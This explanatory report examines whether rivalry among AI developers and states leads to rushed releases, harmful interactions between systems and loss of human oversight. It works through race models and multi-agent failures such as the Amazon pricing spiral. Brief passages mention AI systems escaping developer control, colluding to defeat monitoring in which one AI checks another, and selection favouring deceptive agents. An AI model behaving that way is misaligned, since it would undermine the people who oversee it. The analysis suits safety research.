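# AI competition among states and companies as a source of unstable, fast and poorly overseen systems

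## Who is competing, and what the claim says

Several companies and at least two states are trying to build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many more firms, agencies and armed forces are using those systems. Nobody coordinates these efforts. Some researchers hold that this competition is dangerous in itself, beyond the danger of any one badly built system. They argue that rivalry leads developers to release systems too early, that the systems interact in ways nobody designed, and that they act too fast for people to supervise. Others think the danger is overstated, or that a world with a single dominant AI power would be worse.

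### The developers

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models of the day. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. Four other American companies (xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) also train large models.

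The list of Chinese competitors is longer. Gul names fifteen Chinese companies with their own models and estimates that there are dozens. Some are technology giants, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei. Others started elsewhere. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. The list can also change within weeks. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the competition only in June 2026, with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

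Chinese AI developers are some months behind the leading American ones, though estimates of the gap vary with who measures it and when. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

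Three months later, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, made that estimate of the American lead look too high. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, while costing 40% less. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June, so this was less of a reversal than the title suggests. By late November, opinion had shifted back toward a larger American lead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing US export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

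The gap looks much smaller when measured by performance. The 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford University, put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Both figures can be right, because two models released half a year apart can score almost alike.

Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. On Epoch AI's index, the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Once the weights are public, other people can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer can't take it back.

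The United States and China differ more in money and computing power than in their models' test scores. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports estimates from the Rhodium Group, a research firm. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to double their spending on AI infrastructure this year, to $139 billion, but still puts China's build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level. China's models combined bring in roughly a tenth of the recurring revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic together report. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) plan to spend $650 billion this year, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

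### The governments

The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a strategic asset, but they seem to want different things from it. US officials usually describe the competition as a race. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast transcript from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, includes a clip of Secretary Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, notes that the Trump administration often uses this framing to explain why it wants to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022.

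Beijing puts more weight on adoption. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are aiming for AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, not for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do basically any mental task a human can. They also want a chip industry that can do without American technology. China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* draws a similar contrast in economic terms. American stakeholders are investing historic sums because they expect large productivity gains from frontier AI soon, while China spreads narrower investments across manufacturing and consumer businesses.

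Other states mostly have to choose whose systems to depend on. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who took part in the Brookings discussion, said European governments worry that an American supplier could cut them off and that a Chinese one might bring security risks they can't see.

Very few rules apply to all these actors. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such measures remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

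### The firms that use the models

Most organisations in this competition don't train frontier models but build agents on models trained by others. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code, trading or sending messages, with little human direction. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. Edelman said American companies had told him privately that they were uneasy about running Chinese open models. They ran them anyway because the models cost about 5% as much as American ones and the work didn't require more capable ones.

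A great many agents probably derive from a small number of models. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models that other people had derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because it counts models rather than working agents, and a derived model may go unused.

### Multipolar, race, oversight

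In a multipolar field, several developers or states have comparable AI and none can dictate to the rest. The three leading American companies easily fit this description. It is less clear whether the United States and China do, because that depends on how much a country could do with a seven-month lead.

A race is a contest in which the reward depends on arriving before rivals, so delay puts a competitor at a disadvantage. Much competition isn't a race. For example, a restaurant that opens a month after its neighbour can still fill its tables. Chan and Edelman both reject the race as a description of what the United States and China are doing, though Chan does see a race to AGI among American developers. Edelman cautions that no clear signal will mark AGI's arrival, and he thinks one could argue that a form of it is already here. Competitors may therefore reach AGI without noticing. This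 matters less for the theory of racing than one might expect, because developers change their behaviour when they believe that finishing second would put them at a disadvantage.

Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. It comes in degrees, and military writers describe these by where a person stands relative to the system's loop of sensing, deciding and acting:

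- A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect.
- A human on the loop can watch and intervene, but the system goes ahead unless somebody stops it.
- A human out of the loop does neither.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in late 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). That seems to rule out leaving humans out of the loop in such actions, but it leaves open whether an officer must approve each strike or may simply monitor the system and stop it if necessary.

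### Three links

The claim about competition runs together three separate claims of cause and effect.

Part of the claim is that rivalry leads developers to release systems early. A developer that fears losing its place has a reason to devote less time, computing power and staff to making a system reliable and controllable. The temptation is greater when a disaster would harm everyone, whichever developer caused it, because the developer gets the whole benefit of speed and bears only part of the risk.

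The interaction link connects the number of independent systems to interaction failures, which are harms that arise from how several systems respond to each other, even if each works as intended alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact in use. Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare at the time, but some were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle.

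The claim also says that speed leads to a loss of oversight. At machine speed, systems act and react too quickly for a person to judge each step before it takes effect. A human in the loop, who must approve each step, therefore slows the system down, and a human on the loop, who monitors it and can intervene, may be alerted only after the harm is done.

Any of these three links can hold without the others. A company could rush out a faulty program that screens loan applications overnight, even if no other AI system interacts with it and a clerk has all morning to check the results. Two shops could each test a pricing program for a year, and the programs could still push each other's prices up once both were running. A monopoly electricity company could let software balance its grid in milliseconds, too fast for an operator to approve each step. Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence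 for the other two, and fixing one does not fix the rest. A law that forced every developer to test for six months before release would greatly reduce haste but might do nothing to stop pricing programs from raising each other's prices.

The links can also strengthen each other. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. If they are right, rivalry directly reduces supervision, because firms that keep human approvals lose business to firms that drop them.

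### Competition in building and in using, between firms and between states

Rivals in building AI try to train a better model sooner, which puts pressure on them to cut back testing and security work before release. Those competing to use AI try to get more out of existing models, so they face pressure to delegate more and keep fewer human checks. A bank that has never trained a model can feel this second pressure acutely when a competitor starts approving loans in seconds. According to Edelman, American developers are competing to build better models, while the Chinese government and Chinese developers are competing to apply AI. If so, a halt to frontier training everywhere would leave much of China's competition unaffected.

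It also matters whether the rivals are companies or states. Companies in one country answer to one government, which can in principle impose a common rule on them. States have no authority above them, so they have to rely on agreements that they can check or enforce themselves. The two contests overlap, but ending the rivalry between the United States and China would not end the competition among companies within each country. Gul describes Chinese developers as competing with one another as fiercely as with foreign rivals, and Chan says that the race among American developers drives their enormous spending on data centres.

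### The main views, and where they part

The positions in brief:

- Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who modelled AI development as a race, hold that rivalry can lead developers to trade safety for speed even when all of them would prefer not to.
- Hammond and colleagues, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, hold that systems which are safe on their own can do serious harm together.
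- Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, warns that automated forces reacting to each other could escalate a conflict before people can step in.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.
- Thorbecke, a columnist on Asian technology, sees self-interest as a likelier route to safety than a grand accord, and would welcome a contest over who can control AI best.
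- Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, so that a lead in the right hands is itself a protection.
- Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought fear concentration more, because whoever controlled far superior AI could use it to seize power.

Some of this is a disagreement about values, such as whom to trust with a lead. But a good deal of it turns on four questions of fact:

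1. Do developers with rivals close behind them really take more risk, or do customers, courts and the cost of a public failure hold them back?
2. Do AI systems from different owners destabilise each other when they meet, and if so, is this common or confined to a few settings such as financial markets?
3. Can people still supervise systems that act at machine speed, perhaps with other software to help them, or does oversight become a formality?
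4. Can rivals slow down together and verify that the others have done so, as the 2026 proposals for "pacing" (slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it) require?

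## The view that racing makes developers cut safety

The game-theory model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the starting point for the argument that rivals take more risk than a lone developer would. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

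In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. They call e enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's win. A team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe when e is 0, but considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

### Why the undercutting continues

Suppose two teams have equal capability and know it, and e is 1 for each. If both choose complete safety, they tie, so each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it has the higher score and wins for certain. Its AI then has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the team's expected payoff rises to 0.9.

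The other team is now sure to lose, so its expected payoff is zero. If it drops to 0.8, it wins the race and its expected payoff rises to 0.8. Its rival then expects nothing and has a reason to go lower still. When both teams choose the same safety level s, each expects s/2, but a team that goes very slightly lower is certain to win and expects almost s. The incentive to go lower disappears only at zero, where disaster is certain and both teams expect nothing. Both would have done better by staying at 1, but they can end up at 0 even if both judge the danger correctly.

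Friendlier teams still have this incentive if they are exactly equal. With e at 0.5, each team expects 0.75 at complete safety (a half chance of 1 plus a half chance of 0.5), while a team that cuts safety to 0.9 still expects 0.9.

A gap in capability limits how far teams cut safety. Suppose one team leads by 0.3 and e is 1. The leader can keep its safety at just under 0.3 and still win even if the weaker team takes no precautions, so the undercutting stops there. If e is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win gives it half of 0.6, which is also 0.3. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

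Whether a gap between competitors makes a race safer depends on how hostile the trailing competitor is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analysed states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. A moderately hostile state that is behind avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. Between very hostile states, however, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often.

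### What rivals know about each other

Real teams don't know exactly how they compare with their rivals, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this uncertainty makes the race safer. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ. The higher µ is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on skipping precautions.

Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

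s = µ / (e × n),

again up to a maximum of 1. With e and µ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and when capabilities are public, teams that are close together cut safety sharply. With low enmity and a low µ, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

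This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their version, a lead improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. Public knowledge is then less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm done when states discover they are close. They cite the first atomic bomb as a case where ignorance of a rival's progress did harm. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

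AI developers today are probably closer to the public case, since rankings and test results show roughly where each company's released models stand. The leading models also have similar scores. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much a small lead is worth, which nobody has measured.

### Racing when the prize isn't worth the risk

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms can race even when they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of achieving AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that achieves it only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative.

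Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 1 to its developer and nothing to others, that a catastrophe costs everyone 1, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. A lone firm would expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from building, so it wouldn't build. If a rival is going to build regardless, at the same risk, a firm that stays out expects −0.6, because the catastrophe would hit it too. A firm that joins with even odds of winning expects 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so it joins. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

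This is one possible explanation for why some heads of AI companies warn that AI could cause disaster while spending billions to develop it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different argument. A catastrophe harms a developer equally whether the developer or a rival causes it, so that harm cancels out when the developer compares going first with going second.

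### Two forces, and how much each one matters

A racing developer has two reasons to go too fast. It wants to beat its rivals to the prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure the two separately.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Having a capable AI in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk at each step up in capability. What researchers learn about safety lowers the risk at every later level. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches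 each level, but it also spends more months exposed to that level's monthly risk.

Gan's "value of a month", V, is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. When labs put half their computing power into research, V is 8.3% a month.

Suppose a common rule sets the same pace for every lab. The labs' only cost from another month of delay is that their rewards come later, which Gan puts at r = 0.25% a month. They gain from slowing down until V falls to that level. A racing lab applies a much higher hurdle. It accepts another month only if

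V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning.

The N in front of r comes from the shared hazard. With three labs, one lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that would be removed if all three slowed together, so the benefit has to be three times as large before a lab finds delay worthwhile. That raises the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.75%. The other term comes from the contest and adds 7.5% when κ is 0.075 and π is a half. The total is 8.25%, about 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. For the industry as a whole, the added 7.5% is pure waste, because one of the labs gets the prize at any pace.

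| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the ignored hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger finds every advantage of speed, including a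 better chance at the prize, three times as attractive.

The same calculation implies that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. It also implies that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

### Does each extra developer add to the danger?

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually mean more risk. For instance, when no team knows any team's capability, safety falls in proportion to the number of teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

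Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that the danger grows with the number of firms, but for a different reason. When they divided the same total resources among more firms, each firm put a larger share of its resources into speed, so the same chips and staff produced faster progress and less safety. As a result, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk of doom when there are few firms but raises it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

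In Gan's model, two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into research, with a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50%. Four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows, and finish in 14.6 months with an 81% risk. Gan assumes here that each new lab brings its own computing power, but that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

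Polborn, who co-wrote the AGI race paper, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which found that two rivals are the worst case and that further entrants reduce recklessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the first AI ends the competition and only its safety counts, whereas Polborn assumed that every player ends up with a product and that the least restrained product decides whether there is a catastrophe. A player that loosens its restrictions is more likely to win, but the size of that gain depends on (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four, because a slightly stronger product rarely changes who wins in a crowded field. The result holds as long as the players care more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

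All players end up equally lax, and how lax depends only on the player that values winning most. If a small technical advantage practically guarantees victory, everyone drops all restrictions, even if the prize is tiny compared with the loss. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser can also affect safety.

Adding a sixth developer to a field of five therefore does not always increase the risk. The effect depends on whether newcomers compete for existing resources or bring their own, and on whether the losers' systems can also cause the disaster. A fixed pool of resources seems fairly realistic over a year or two, because new developers need chips and researchers that others also want. The effect of going from one developer to two is less controversial, since in all four of these models a single developer takes more care over this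 particular risk than two rivals do.

### What would happen if labs published everything

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab immediately publishes every finding about capabilities, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. All the labs then work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead by working faster, because its discoveries move its rivals forward just as much, so the contest disappears. Publication also removes the shared hazard problem. A lab's research now changes the danger and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion, so the lab weighs the two as the whole industry would.

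This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. They considered teams that reveal how capable they are but keep the capability to themselves, whereas Gan considers teams that give the capability away. A developer that publishes its test scores but keeps its methods secret fits Armstrong and colleagues' case.

Real publication falls well short of the ideal in Gan's model, as Gan acknowledges. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which brings back some of the contest. Labs may also keep their best work private. The model leaves out that foreign rivals can read the findings too. Even the Chinese developers that release their models' weights don't fit the assumption, since they publish finished models rather than each discovery as they make it. The result is best read as an explanation of why labs hurry, which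 is that they can keep a lead.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months under racing, the three companies and the 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are assumptions based on the group's judgement, not measurements. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that half of it goes to research at full speed, then fitted κ so that racing labs would choose that half. The contest's 7.5% is therefore the amount Gan needed to add to the other forces to make labs go that fast. The calibration indicates how much the prize would have to matter for labs to race at this pace, but it is no evidence that real labs do so.

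The 69 months is an output of the model, and it is fairly stable. When Gan varied the full-speed period from 9 to 36 months, the period under a common rule ranged only from 63 to 84 months. But this is the pace that would suit the labs jointly. The calculation leaves out what customers would gain from getting better models sooner and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs.

The fit breaks down in several places:

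- If the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on 50% research. The same total danger falls in fewer months, so hurrying through saves more exposure and delay is worth less. With κ kept at its original value, the labs race at the 95% maximum.
- If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, labs would go faster than the assumed pace even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan's answer is that those figures cover all possible futures, while the model starts from a takeoff at full speed, where the risk should be higher.
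- Gan assumed that a year's pause for safety work would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the pause left it above about 49%, the fit would fail.

I think the last of these is less a problem for the algebra than for anyone quoting the results, because the difference between 40% and 49% is small compared with the uncertainty about the effect of a pause.

The model still works at a full-speed risk of 25%. Racing then carries a 25% risk, still much higher than the 3.8% under a common rule. On average, the contest accounts for 44% of that gap and the shared hazard for more than half.

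### Does speed really cost safety?

A critic could object that Armstrong and colleagues assume their conclusion. Their model subtracts safety from a team's score, so teams that want to win cut safety.

This criticism applies less to some of the later models. Gan keeps the share of computing power spent on safety fixed, so a racing lab never cuts it. Racing is dangerous in this model because it leaves fewer months to learn. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise assume that safety advances at a constant rate that the firms can't change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue similarly, without equations, that faster progress gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability before the next one arrives. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs responded by racing harder, and the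 risk fell only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same share under a common rule.

However, this argument works only if researchers learn more about safety over time. If Gan assumes they learn nothing, delay only prolongs the exposure to dangerous models. V is then negative at every pace, and labs have no reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

The conflict between performance and safety can also vary in strength. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) represent that strength with a number, θ, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. If θ is 0.5, a 10% gain in performance lowers safety by about 5% for the same safety spending, which they call a safety tax. If θ is zero, better performance doesn't make safety harder to achieve, though a chip used for one still isn't available for the other. They note that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both capable and safe.

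Competition can also increase safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency faces penalties or damage to its reputation. An agency that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The wish to take business from rivals also drives Gan's contest, but here it favours safety. The provider, however, may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its own safety work.

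Tsoy limits the argument to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes. An agency soon hears about bad advice from angry customers, and it loses money while its more careful competitors don't. But customers can't complain in advance about a flaw that appears only once a model is capable enough to escape its developer's control, and the damage would spread beyond the company that caused it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, have this kind of flaw in mind when they argue that it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety. The assumption that developers gain by trading safety for speed therefore looks weak for faults that buyers can see and punish, but considerably more plausible for hidden ones.

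## The view that systems safe on their own can fail together

In the race models, the danger comes from developers accepting more risk than they would without rivals. But interaction failures could happen even if every company were careful and every system did what its owner asked.

### Two booksellers and a $23 million book

The simplest example involves two short programs with hardly any intelligence. In spring 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes reloading the page repeatedly until he understood why.

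Amazon lets outside sellers use programs that set prices based on competitors' prices, as The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explained. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book, so it would have to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered one, and it set a higher price to cover that. It could hope to attract a buyer at that price because it had a much longer record of good customer ratings.

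One full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. That is a rise of 27% a round, which doubles the price roughly every three days. Starting from the first price Eisen saw, the two multipliers give this sequence:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| One round later | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| Two rounds later | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

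Eisen recorded the last of these prices as $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the calculated figure. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which he saw on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed. Its price fell to $106.23 the next day, and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97, still 1.27059 times profnath's price.

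The general rule is short. If one seller multiplies its rival's price by a and the other multiplies by b, a starting price p becomes

p × (a × b)ⁿ

after n rounds. When a × b is greater than 1, the price grows without limit. When it is less than 1, the price shrinks every round, towards zero or whatever minimum the sellers have set. Since profnath used 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% was enough to start the spiral.

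Prices settle at a sensible level only if the product of the two sellers' multipliers is below 1 and something, such as a seller's costs, anchors the price. Suppose bordeebook had charged 0.8 times profnath's price plus $20. The product would be 0.79864, and bordeebook's price would approach $20 / (1 − 0.79864), or about $99, from any starting point. If the product is above 1, adding a fixed sum doesn't stop the rise.

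Testing each program against an ordinary shopkeeper would not have revealed the problem. If the shopkeeper kept the price at $100, profnath's program would have chosen $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and both would have stayed there. The 27% growth rate arose only because the two programs reacted to each other's prices. A price ceiling in either program would have ended the spiral, but Eisen notes that neither had such a check.

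Buyers could still get a used copy for about $35, so the episode did little harm. People worry more about similar loops where there is no cheap alternative, as in the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading programs contributed to a plunge in US share prices.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

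Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, but only if everyone picks the same side. Hammond and colleagues paired a model trained on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles with one trained on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

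Agents with partly different goals are in conflict, in the broad sense used here, whenever they end up with an outcome that they could have made better for at least one of them without making any other worse off. Wars and lawsuits usually fit this definition, and so does overfishing. On a smaller scale, if many people's AI assistants each book a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use.

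Collusion is cooperation where people were relying on competition. For instance, competing pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without being told to. Collusion also matters for safety research, because some plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and the check is worthless if the two systems cooperate.

Better AI should reduce miscoordination, since more capable agents can better communicate with and predict each other. But it may not reduce conflict or collusion, because an agent that is better at pursuing its owner's interests may also be better at pursuing them at everyone else's expense.

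### Why loyal agents can still fight

Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that an AI system acts according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. Alignment in this sense doesn't make the system cooperate with other people's systems. Owners have different interests, and each system may have information that the others lack.

Suppose an agent is selling something for an owner who would accept any price above $40. The buyer values it at either $50 or $100, with equal probability, and only the buyer's agent knows which. If the seller's agent asks for $50, it is sure to sell and gain $10. If it asks for $100, it has a 50% chance of gaining $60, or $30 on average. A loyal agent therefore asks for $100. Half the time, the buyer's equally loyal agent refuses, and the buyer and seller lose a deal at $45 that would have suited them both.

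Making the agents more intelligent doesn't remove the problem. In this hypothetical sale, the buyer's agent could truthfully say that its owner values the item at only $50, but it would have the same reason to say this if the owner valued it at $100. A government that doesn't know how hard its rival would fight faces the same choice between a modest demand and a risky one.

Two sides that both prefer peace may also fail to agree on it if neither can bind itself to keep its promises. Hammond and colleagues list this inability, along with uncertainty about the other side, as a major cause of costly conflict. But an agent that can bind itself can also make more credible threats, and it may be unable to back down from a commitment it made by mistake.

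AI might also make some of these problems easier to solve. Because agents are programs, their owners could in principle let other agents inspect parts of their code or verify selected facts, which human negotiators can't offer. AI systems might find deals that people would overlook, or monitor compliance with them. Hammond and colleagues take these possibilities seriously but note that much of the work is still theoretical.

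### What makes these failures more likely

Hammond and colleagues describe seven risk factors, including commitment problems and selection pressure. Selection pressure arises because developers and users keep the agents that perform well and discard the rest. If performing well means doing better than other agents, this process can favour aggression or deception, even if nobody asks for these traits. For example, each customer might simply choose the negotiating agent that gets the best deals.

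Agents that learn from experience can also destabilise each other by changing at the same time. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Under fairly modest conditions, a single program using it will find the best strategy. When several programs use it together, each one's learning changes the problem the others are trying to solve, and their strategies can cycle indefinitely. Theoretical work suggests that with more agents, chaotic behaviour can become the norm. However, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos among frontier systems in 2025.

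How agents are connected also matters. A developer could update one model and unintentionally connect or disconnect thousands of services that use it. The update might pass all the developer's own tests and still abruptly change the wider network.

### Why shared models fail together

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents built on the same few models would share weaknesses. A flaw that makes one misread an unusual situation could make all of them misread it at once, and an attacker who found a way to manipulate one could use it on the others.

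Sharing a model is dangerous even when the model is fairly reliable. Suppose ten banks have AI systems that each fail on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten banks use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the chance is 1 in 100.

Each bank sees the same failure rate in both cases, so a bank that examined only its own records would find no reason to change its supplier, although the country would be much safer if some banks switched. Real models fall between these extremes, because even competing developers train on overlapping data.

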